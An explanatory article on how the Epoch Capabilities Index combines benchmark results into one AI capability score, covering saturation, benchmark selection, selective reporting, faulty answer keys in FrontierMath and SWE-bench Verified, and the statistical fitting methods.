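# The Epoch Capabilities Index and how fast it says frontier AI is improving

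## What the index measures and why it was built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for how capable an AI model is. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres, computes it from each model's results on dozens of tests. Most of the models are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The scale has no upper limit. The best models scored about 130 in mid-2024 and about 166 in September 2026. Epoch publishes the scores on a public leaderboard and uses them to estimate how quickly AI is improving.

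### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. MMLU, for instance, consists of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs in real software that the model has to fix. The index uses results expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, so a model that solves 30 of 100 problems scores 0.3.

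As AI models improve, their scores on a benchmark rise until the best models are all so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Researchers call this saturation. Most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years, and some within months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's collection of mathematics problems, rose quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, scored 88%, and OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model. Epoch revised the problem set during this period, so the first and last of these scores may not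 be strictly comparable. Still, the next model can exceed OpenAI's figure by at most two percentage points, however much better it is.

The same thing happens at the bottom of the range. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2, which would both score zero on FrontierMath although GPT-2 was much more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A benchmark is informative only while models score in the middle of its range, which they pass through quickly.

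This makes any single benchmark a bad record of long-run progress. WinoGrande scores rise and then go flat, while FrontierMath scores stay near zero for years and then shoot up, so progress seems to have stopped on one test and only just begun on the other. Both shapes largely reflect how hard the test is relative to the models' abilities. Ho and colleagues note that even a run of benchmarks saturating one after another is hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance how much harder each one was than the last.

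### Comparing models that took different tests

Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one creates a second problem, because two models can be compared directly only if both have scores on the same benchmark. If one model scores 80% on MMLU and another scores 30% on FrontierMath, either could be more capable. Researchers often have no scores for older models on newer benchmarks, and developers choose which results to report for their own models.

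Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and they have long had a way to solve it. Suppose Anna got 75% on one maths paper and Ben got 65% on another. Those marks alone don't show who is stronger, because Ben's paper may have been harder. Now suppose thirty other pupils sat both papers and averaged 80% on Anna's and 55% on Ben's, so Ben's was clearly harder for them. Anna scored a little below their average and Ben scored above it, so Ben is probably the stronger pupil despite his lower mark. Anna and Ben can be compared without sitting the same exam because other pupils sat both.

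The index can also compare models that have no benchmarks in common. Suppose some pupils sat exams one and two, and others sat exams two and three. A pupil who sat only exam one can then be compared with a pupil who sat only exam three. In the same way, a 2023 model with scores only on easy benchmarks can be compared with a 2026 model with scores only on hard ones, provided enough models in between have scores on both kinds. Epoch calls this "stitching" benchmarks together.

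According to Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models count as more capable "if they score well on difficult benchmarks", while benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models fail to score highly on them. Because each definition depends on the other, Epoch AI estimates capabilities and difficulties together, using the values that best reproduce all the scores in the data. Nobody decides by hand that FrontierMath is harder than MMLU. The method, called item response theory, has long been used in educational testing to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Epoch AI also compares it to chess, where players and puzzles can be rated on the same scale.

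Anna and Ben both sat maths papers, so the analogy assumes that the tests measure similar abilities. If hers had been French and his physics, we could still have used the thirty pupils who sat both papers to calculate a number, but it would mean less. Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully captures what a model can do, and that they used one to see how well the simplest version would work.

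### The S-shaped link between capability and score

Subtracting marks is not enough to put exams on one scale. The 25-mark gap between the two exams above holds for average pupils, but a very strong pupil might get 100% on both, and a very weak one close to zero on both. The index therefore needs a rule for how a score changes as capability rises, and Ho and colleagues chose a curve shaped like a stretched-out S.

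Suppose a high jumper faces a hundred bars, most of them near 1.50 metres, with a few as low as 1.20 and a few as high as 1.80. Her score is the share of bars she clears. If she improves from 1.10 metres to 1.15, her score stays at zero. Around 1.50, each extra centimetre lets her clear several more bars. Above 1.80, she clears them all, and further improvement doesn't change her score. A graph of her score against the height she can jump starts flat, climbs, and ends flat.

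The height she can jump corresponds to a model's capability. The height at which she clears half the bars corresponds to the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%. If the bars all lie within a few centimetres of 1.50 metres, the S is steep, and a jumper who reaches the lowest bar will soon clear the highest. A benchmark like this saturates quickly once models reach that level. Wider spacing makes the S less steep, and the benchmark stays useful over a longer stretch of progress.

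Real benchmarks differ from this picture at both ends. Blind guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%, so the curve starts there instead of at zero, and mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can keep the best possible score below 100%. The curve is also flat at both ends, so a wide range of capabilities fits almost the same score, which is why Epoch AI warns against reading much into scores near 0% or 100%.

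### Who made the index, and for what purpose

Epoch launched the index in October 2025, using nearly 40 benchmarks, and the paper followed before the end of the year. Three of its five authors, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and David Atanasov, worked at Epoch. The other two, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which also paid for the research. Epoch says that it wrote the paper with members of the laboratory's AGI Safety & Alignment team, and that the index is an independent Epoch product to which it has full rights. The index uses the same method as the paper, but it runs on continuously updated data and reports results on a different numerical scale.

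The funding creates a possible conflict of interest, because the index ranks Gemini models made by a sponsor, Google DeepMind. The paper shows no obvious favour to Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's GPT-5 ranks first in it. Epoch has also published the code, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and see what changes. The choice of benchmarks is harder to audit, since it depends on Epoch's judgement and on what results exist.

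Epoch AI says it built the index to compare models over periods longer than any one benchmark stays useful. It likens the index to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad underlying capability that helps with many tasks. Epoch accepts that, as a result, a highly specialised model may score low while being excellent in its own field, and that a score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. In this respect the index is less concrete than the best-known similar measure, the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

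The index is cheap to produce because Epoch combines existing results, whereas leaderboards built on users' votes need a crowd to compare models' answers. It also makes few assumptions. The calculation does not use a model's release date or the amount of computing power used to train it. If the best scores rise steadily from year to year, that steadiness therefore cannot come from an assumption about time, though it could still come from the choice of benchmarks.

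Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the scores to forecast the capabilities of future models. They also used the scores to estimate how quickly developers are learning to reach a given capability with less computing power. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed falls about sixfold each year. Finally, they tested whether the method would reveal a sudden acceleration in capabilities. Some researchers expect one if AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, and Epoch AI hopes that monitoring the index would give the world earlier warning of it.

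### Some scores, and what "frontier" means

These scores come from the version of the data that Epoch AI used in 2026 to describe the recent trend. Epoch set the scale by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two have no margin of error.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Meta | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
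| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Epoch recalculates all the scores together whenever it adds data, so scores move by a point or so between editions, and a model's score can change even if its own results have not.

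Newer models have since taken the record. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts those two models at the top of the index. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Even so, Hong's main finding is that none of the six models Epoch tried on real tasks from its own work, including these two, met the standard it expects of an employee.

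Most statements about the pace of AI concern frontier models, which are those that had the highest score of any model released so far when they came out. GPT-4 is a frontier model because no earlier model scored higher, even though hundreds of later ones have. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February 2026 but is not a frontier model, because GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155.1 two months earlier.

A difference of a tenth of a point is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so the exact list of leaders is partly luck. The same is true of the most famous change of leader, the end of GPT-4's long lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, reporting an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, dates that change to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and counts 17 changes of leader after it, with leaders staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points,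 and the intervals around the two scores overlap almost completely. The general rise of the frontier is much more certain than the order of any two neighbouring models on it.

Epoch AI uses these scores to make two claims about speed. The first is that the frontier gains roughly 14 to 16 points a year. Epoch AI's own figure is 14 for the period since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in a long written chain of steps before they answer. Other periods and editions of the data give slightly higher figures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* makes the second claim, that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024.

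The table above is a poor guide to that second claim because GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out, so any count that begins with it makes the following year look slow. The best score rose by about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 20 points in the next 14 months or less, to GPT-5, which looks like a nearly sixfold increase in speed. Epoch's comparison starts earlier. In the edition it used, GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scores 118.6 and GPT-4, from a year later, scores 125.8, a gain of about seven points. The estimate of the earlier pace therefore depends on a few old models whose scores are quite uncertain. In that edition, the interval around GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7.

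## Choosing the benchmarks, models and scores

The index is built from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the cells are empty, because nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 cells, about a fifth, or an average of about seven scores per model.

Epoch AI has since enlarged the table, and its *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models in September 2026. Part of the growth comes from counting versions of the same benchmark separately, since four of the 59 are old and new versions of FrontierMath. Epoch has also dropped some of the paper's benchmarks, such as the video test VideoMME, and added newer ones, such as Humanity's Last Exam. It left out METR's time-horizon tasks at launch but now includes them, so the index and METR's own measure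 are no longer fully independent.

### What the benchmarks test

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. It then added a set of older and easier tests on purpose, because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. These are some of the 59:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Who supplies the scores |
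|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Solve problems written by expert mathematicians | Epoch |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Solve competition mathematics problems | Epoch |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level word problems | Developers |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | Epoch |
| Aider Polyglot | Write code in several programming languages | Leaderboard |
| GSO | Make existing software run faster | Leaderboard |
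| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Carry out tasks by typing commands to a computer | Leaderboard |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Epoch |
| OSWorld | Operate ordinary desktop programs | Leaderboard |
| GeoBench | Name the country where a picture was taken | Leaderboard |
| Lech Mazur Writing | Write short stories | Leaderboard |
| Chess Puzzles | Find the best move | Epoch |
| TriviaQA | Answer general-knowledge questions | Developers |
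| WinoGrande | Resolve ambiguous sentences with common sense | Developers |

By a rough count, eight of the 59 entries test mathematics and at least seven test software engineering, together about a quarter of the list. Several others also require the model to write code, such as WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. Cybersecurity is nearly absent, and Epoch AI had to bring in 34 extra benchmarks to build a separate cybersecurity score, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. These counts are only a rough guide to the balance of the index, because some benchmarks affect the scores much more than others.

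The subjects also change as the benchmarks get harder. Most of the easy ones are about language, general knowledge and common sense, while many of the hard ones are about mathematics, programming and operating a computer. So when a 2026 model scores 30 points above a 2023 model on the index, the comparison is partly between results in different subjects.

### Turning results into fractions

Only results between 0 and 1 can enter the table, because the S-shaped curve runs between those limits. This excludes Elo ratings, which are used in chess and depend on wins and losses against particular opponents. WebDev Arena, for example, produces such ratings from people's votes on which of two models built the better web page. A rating of 1,300 isn't a fraction of a maximum score, so it can't be placed on the curve. The index therefore leaves out most direct evidence of which models people prefer.

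When a benchmark published several scores, Ho and colleagues used the one that most resembled a percentage of correct answers and best represented the test as a whole. For GeoBench, they used the share of countries that a model named correctly. For DeepResearch Bench, which tests the writing of research reports, they used the accuracy of the citations, a narrower measure than the quality of the report.

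Epoch then corrects for guessing. On a four-option test, it stretches the scale until the guessing score of 25% becomes zero and 100% stays where it is:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

A raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. Without this step, the weakest models would seem to know a quarter of the material.

A few models score below the guessing rate. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over Epoch AI's 16 runs of GPQA Diamond, because it often failed to give its answer in the required format and received no marks for those questions. The formula turns that into minus 13%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers any score above 0.999 to 0.999. The model's near-zero score therefore reflects its formatting as much as its knowledge of science.

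### Which models qualify

Ho and colleagues concentrated on well-known models and avoided versions tuned heavily for one test. Many teams, for example, have built scaffolds (software that controls a model and gives it tools) specifically to raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified. Such a system usually has one excellent result and few others, so including it would add an inflated score and hardly any links between benchmarks.

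For a similar reason, the paper dropped every model with results on fewer than four benchmarks. When the researchers relaxed this rule, most scores stayed about the same, but more models scored surprisingly high or low. The index has kept the four-benchmark minimum. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, has a score on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index but none on the general one.

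Even four results can leave a model's capability very uncertain. If a model scores 97%, 98% and 99% on three old tests and 1% on a very hard one, its capability lies somewhere in the wide gap in difficulty between the old tests and the hard one, but the scores don't show where. Scores of 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% would give a much more precise estimate. Epoch therefore tightened the rule in late 2026 to require at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after the corrections. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including the extreme ones.

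The new rule makes individual scores more reliable, but it could delay scores for the models that matter most for the trend. A new model that gets over 90% on nearly every benchmark can't be given a score until somebody has run it on enough harder tests.

Epoch also leaves out models released before 2023. When a commenter on the launch post suggested that old models could not take new tests, Epoch replied that there was no technical obstacle, but that there was too little data and noisy estimates could mislead people. The paper's data included around 100 scores for the earlier period and 1,324 for the later one. GPT-3.5, released in 2022, has a score only because Epoch added some older models back for its analysis of whether progress sped up.

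### Taking each model's best result

Many recent models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, and their scores depend on that choice. Epoch used to treat each setting as a separate entry. One of its older tables lists GPT-5 nano on high at 138.8 and GPT-5 mini on medium at 142.0. Epoch also originally fixed a specific setting, GPT-5 on medium, at 150.

Mordi, writing for the news site Aigazine in March 2026, reported that Epoch had switched to one score per model. The index now takes a model's highest result on each benchmark, regardless of the reasoning setting or which company's servers ran it. It combines results only when they share a model name and release date, so the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on different days remain separate.

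Epoch made the change because it wants to know the upper end of what each model can do. A model with five settings also no longer appears five times in the table. But a model's best mathematics score can come from one setting and its best coding score from another, so the result may describe a combination that nobody has used. The result also doesn't account for cost, and the longest reasoning is usually the most expensive.

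Taking the highest of several results also tends to inflate a model's score, because the highest result is often partly luck. Suppose four settings of a model would each get 50% in the long run, with a typical random error of three percentage points. The best of the four will average about 53%. On Epoch's fitted curves, three percentage points near the middle correspond to about 1.5 index points on WeirdML and 0.6 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The distortion is therefore probably small compared with a yearly gain of 14 to 16 index points, but it favours recent models because older ones had fewer settings to try.

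### Who ran the tests

Epoch ran 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself. It takes results for another 32 from outside leaderboards and for the remaining 14 from developers' reports on their own models.

Epoch's own runs are the easiest to compare because it uses the same documented settings for every model and usually repeats the test. It ran most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Outside results vary more in their methods, which can change the scores. The Decoder, reporting on Epoch's research, says one model's GPQA Diamond score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved scores by up to 11 percentage points.

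Developers' own scores can therefore differ from Epoch's even when nobody is being dishonest. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch measured 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch attributed the gap to settings but could not identify which ones.

That gap seems to have been unusual. Epoch AI later took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published GPQA Diamond score with its own. The published score for GPT-5 was 85.7%, compared with Epoch's 84.5%, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 69.8%, compared with 67%. On average, the published scores were less than one percentage point higher, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. This is good evidence against routine exaggeration on GPQA Diamond, but it doesn't cover other benchmarks or results that developers chose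 not to publish.

Selective reporting is harder to detect because it involves no false numbers. A developer can run ten tests on a model and publish only the six that went well. The index doesn't account for why a score is missing, so it would rate the model only on those six results.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick their best results. It says that its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce the effect because they report scores "regardless of outcome". That is convincing for Epoch's runs but less certain for leaderboards, since some accept outside submissions and Epoch relies on the organisers to check them.

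Of the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores, all but the cybersecurity test Cybench date from 2022 or earlier, and most are now too easy to separate the leading models. Selective reporting on them would therefore mainly affect models from 2023, which is some further reassurance about the scores of recent models. If the developers of those 2023 models published only flattering results, the index rates the models too highly and understates the progress made since.

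### Training towards the tests

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on problems that closely resemble a benchmark's, or on the benchmark's own questions if they have leaked onto the internet. The model then does better on the test than its general ability would suggest. This is a particular worry with FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for its development and, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses, has exclusive access to some of the problems.

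To test whether developers train towards the benchmarks they advertise, Ho and colleagues divided benchmarks into two groups. They counted a benchmark as a likely target if at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. This group included SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, but not GeoBench or SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning. If developers do train towards the likely targets, their models should seem more capable on those benchmarks than on the others.

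The researchers compared nine benchmarks that developers had advertised with ten that no developer had advertised. They used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards so that the two groups would be about equally hard. They estimated every model's capability from each group separately. To put both sets of estimates on one scale, they needed one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

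Models averaged 0.12 capability units (the paper's own measure) higher on the advertised tests, or about three points on the index. The paper calls this a sixth of a year's progress, which is correct for the pace after April 2024, when the frontier gained 0.69 units a year. At the paper's average pace of 0.55 units a year, it is more than a fifth of a year, or between two and three months.

A gap of this size could easily be chance. Any two groups of benchmarks will give slightly different results, so the researchers also split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each linking benchmark, and measured how often a random split produced a gap at least as large. That proportion, the p-value, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so about one random split in five produced a gap that large. The usual threshold for statistical significance is a p-value below 0.05.

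This rules out a very large effect of the kind the test looks for, but not a moderate one. With so few benchmarks, one or two unusual ones can shift a whole group's average. If the random gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the observed gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.26 units to count as significant. That is four to six months of progress at the average pace, so the test could easily have missed inflation equal to three months of progress.

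The grouping is also only a rough guide to which tests developers train for, because a developer may report a score on a test without having trained for it. Heavy training in a subject such as competition mathematics may raise scores on both advertised and unadvertised mathematics tests, and comparing the groups would then not reveal the effect. The groups also differ in subject, so a gap between them might only mean that models are better at programming than at recognising places in pictures.

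Inflated scores distort the measured pace of progress mainly if the inflation has grown. If training towards tests had raised every model's score by the same 0.12 units, the frontier would be too high throughout, but its yearly gain would be unchanged. If developers have trained towards tests more each year, some of the measured progress is not real. Ho and colleagues' average over all models cannot distinguish between these two cases.

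Epoch AI accepts that the index may overrate some models for this reason. It adds that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to train more aggressively for benchmarks, so the index may understate how far these models lag behind others.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

Two of the best-known benchmarks in the index turned out to have serious errors in 2026. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the original set.

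In the old version of the three easier tiers, 43% of the problems were faulty, so a model that solved everything correctly would have scored only about 57%. Anyone who assumed the maximum was 100% would have thought such a model could still improve a lot.

Epoch corrects the old results by dividing them by the highest possible score, so a 40% on the old version of those tiers becomes 0.40 / 0.57, or 70%. This assumes that models scored zero on the faulty problems. If a model sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the answer key, its corrected score will be slightly too high.

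The index treats the old and new versions as separate benchmarks. Where a model has results on both, Epoch uses only the new one, so the same problems don't count twice. Older models that haven't been retested keep their corrected old scores. One drawback is that no model contributes both scores, so Epoch has to infer the relative difficulty of the two versions from models' results on other benchmarks. The damage to the rankings was probably limited. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's posts on the subject, reports that scores rose while the order of the models stayed broadly similar.

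SWE-bench Verified has no corrected version in the index. OpenAI created it by selecting problems from an older benchmark, and Epoch AI once judged its error rate to be "relatively low". OpenAI then examined the 27.6% of its problems that models most often failed to solve. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, which suggests that a model that writes correct code but cannot guess what the faulty tests require would score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

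OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise scores, while the faulty tests lower them. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A model that has memorised the original fix may even pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Epoch still included it in the index in September 2026.

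## Fitting capabilities and difficulties together

To estimate capabilities and difficulties together, Epoch needs a formula that predicts scores from them. A computer can then search for the capabilities and difficulties that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

### The equation

The formula is the S-shaped curve from the high-jump example, written out:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

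C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The term exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Each model has the same C on every benchmark, and each benchmark has the same D and α for every model. The formula therefore cannot represent a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at programming.

The expected score depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty. When the gap is zero, the exponential term equals 1 and the expected score is 50%. As a model's capability rises above a benchmark's difficulty, the term shrinks towards zero and the expected score approaches 100%, while as capability falls below difficulty, the term grows without limit and the expected score approaches 0%.

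The slope sets how quickly this happens. Epoch AI illustrates it with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

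A model with an ECI score of 145 should get nearly the same score on WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model five ECI points higher should score 10 percentage points more on WeirdML and 24 more on ARC-AGI. If the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, its ARC-AGI score will rise from 20% to 80% in less than a year, but the same rise on WeirdML will take about two and a half years.

Near the middle of the curve, one more ECI point raises a benchmark score by about a quarter of the slope, or 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI.

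### Stitching two benchmarks by hand

Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds. A score of 88% means odds of 88 to 12, or about 7.3. The natural logarithm (ln) of the odds is called the log-odds, and for 88% it is about 2.0. Log-odds are useful here because equal steps in capability produce equal steps in log-odds, while the corresponding steps in percentage points shrink near 0% and 100%.

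Suppose there are three models and two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, each with a slope of 0.1. Model A has a score only on the easy benchmark, Model C only on the hard one, and Model B on both.

| Result | Log-odds | Position of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark | 0 | Level with the easy benchmark |
| Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark | 2.0 | 20 points above the easy benchmark |
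| Model B scores 27% on the hard benchmark | −1.0 | 10 points below the hard benchmark |
| Model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark | 1.0 | 10 points above the hard benchmark |

Models A and B both took the easy benchmark, and their scores put Model B 20 points above Model A. Model B is 10 points below the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark is 30 points harder than the easy one. Model C is 10 points above the hard benchmark, which puts it 40 points above Model A, even though Models A and C have no benchmark in common.

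The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for Model A on the hard benchmark and about 98% for Model C on the easy one. Anyone could check these predictions by running the two tests. But the calculation gives only distances, so Epoch still has to choose anchors before it can give a model a score of 130 or 150.

The estimates for the hard benchmark and Model C depend on Model B's scores. If a lucky run had given Model B 90% on the easy benchmark, both estimates would rise by about two points, even though Model C had not changed. The error would be much larger near the ceiling. At this slope, going from 98% to 99% adds seven points, while going from 50% to 51% adds 0.4. A model that links two benchmarks is therefore most useful if it scores in the middle range on both.

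GPT-5 mini, for example, links two benchmarks in this way. In an older edition of the index, Epoch AI recorded its scores as 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.1, those two scores alone would put FrontierMath's difficulty about 27 points above OTIS Mock AIME's.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, but the same kind of comparison gives their relative sizes. Suppose two models score 40% and 60% on one benchmark, and 20% and 80% on another. The capability gap between the models is the same, but their log-odds differ by 0.8 on the first benchmark and 2.8 on the second, so the second must be about 3.4 times as steep.

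### Finding a compromise with least squares

Real benchmarks have many models in common, and those models' scores rarely imply the same gap in difficulty. If a fourth model in the example scored 80% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, its scores would imply a gap of 24 points, whereas Model B's imply 30. No set of capabilities and difficulties can reproduce all these scores exactly.

The usual solution is least squares. You square the difference between each predicted and actual score, then look for the numbers that make the sum of these squares as small as possible. In the example, this puts the hard benchmark about 26.5 points above the easy one. The predictions for the two linking models are then off by two to three percentage points each, in opposite directions.

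Ho and colleagues used this method on their 1,324 scores. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, they had 253 numbers to estimate, about one for every five scores. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. Standard software then adjusted all of them together until the total error stopped falling, which took a few seconds.

Plain least squares has trouble with extreme results. If a model got 100% on every benchmark it took, a higher capability would always fit its scores slightly better, and the estimate would rise without limit. The researchers therefore added a penalty on large values, with a strength of 0.1. Epoch AI gives the full quantity that its version of the method minimises:

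sum of squared errors + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (sum of all C², D² and α²)

Fitting M models and B benchmarks together means estimating M + 2B − 2 parameters. Each model has one parameter and each benchmark has two, but the choice of scale fixes two of the total.

With the paper's data, that count is 253, so the multiplier is about 0.0004. GPT-5's capability of 2.65, in the paper's units, would add 0.0028 to the total, as much as mispredicting one score by about five percentage points. This penalty hardly affects a model with a dozen informative scores. It matters more for a model with only a few extreme scores, whose estimated capability it pulls towards zero.

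Least squares gives one best value for each model but doesn't measure its uncertainty, so Ho and colleagues made error bars by moving one capability at a time until the total error had grown by 5%. A long bar means that a wide range of values for that model is consistent with the data. The 5% cut-off is arbitrary, so the bar doesn't correspond to a particular probability.

The method also treats all errors of the same size alike. An error of six percentage points counts the same whether the expected score was 50% or 98%, and whether the benchmark's results are steady or erratic.

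### The Bayesian fit

Epoch has since moved the index to a Bayesian method that keeps the same S-shaped curve. The method starts with a prior, which is a range of possible values for each unknown number, and uses the scores to work out how plausible each combination of values is. This gives a range of values for each model instead of a single value.

To judge plausibility, Epoch needs an assumption about how far real scores stray from expected ones. It uses the beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that must lie between 0 and 1. Epoch AI sets its standard deviation, the typical size of an error, as follows:

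standard deviation = 2σ × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Here σ is the benchmark's noise level, which equals the standard deviation of the score when the expected score is 50%. If σ is 0.1, the typical error is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and just under 3 at 98%. A shortfall of 6 points is unremarkable in the middle of the range but surprising near the top. That seems right for a sound benchmark, since the score of a model that can solve nearly everything has little room to vary.

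Assuming smaller errors near the ceiling is less appropriate for a benchmark with faulty questions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested that a model writing correct code might still score no more than about 84%. If the curve predicts 98% for that model and σ is 0.1, a score of 84% is about five standard deviations too low. The fit then has to treat the benchmark as harder, shallower or noisier, or the model as less capable. Least squares has the same weakness, but probably in a milder form, because it doesn't assume smaller errors near the ceiling.

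Epoch estimates a separate noise level, σ, for each benchmark, so an unexpected result on a noisy benchmark shifts a model's estimated capability less than the same result on a more consistent one.

Epoch uses very loose priors on capability and difficulty, treating every value from −50 to 50 on an internal scale as equally plausible before it sees the scores. A one-unit gain in capability raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark of typical slope, so a 100-unit range rules out practically nothing, and the scores alone determine where the models end up on the scale.

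The slopes and noise levels have tighter priors that depend on the other benchmarks. Epoch assumes that slopes vary around a typical value, and estimates from the data how much they vary. If a benchmark has only a handful of scores, its estimated slope stays close to the typical one unless those scores clearly support a different slope. A benchmark with a hundred scores can have almost any slope that fits them. But the prior allows only positive slopes, so the fit never predicts that more capable models will do worse on a benchmark.

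There are too many possible combinations of values to check them all, so Epoch uses PyMC, a software library for Bayesian statistics, to sample them. The program moves from one combination to the next and spends more time among the plausible ones. Epoch runs four of these walks, known as chains, and normally keeps 1,000 combinations, or draws, from each.

Each draw contains a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. A model's published ECI is its average capability over the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

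The main practical difficulty is that the unknowns are correlated. If the hard benchmark in the example were five points harder, Model C would have to be about five points more capable. A sampler that doesn't account for this takes small, inefficient steps, and Epoch found that it needed about 12,000 draws per chain. Epoch now runs a short pilot to measure these correlations, then uses them in the main run, which saves time without changing the results.

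Epoch accepts a run only if the four chains agree closely and the draws for each unknown are worth at least 400 independent ones. Successive draws resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent draw would. If a run fails, the program repeats it with more draws. These checks can show when the program hasn't found the answer to Epoch's equation, but not whether the equation itself is wrong.

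### What changed with the switch

Epoch AI changed methods some time between December 2025, when the paper came out, and late 2026. It says the advantage of Bayesian modelling is that it "naturally incorporates uncertainty in its outputs". The separate noise levels and the smaller errors expected near 0% and 100% also address weaknesses of the older fit.

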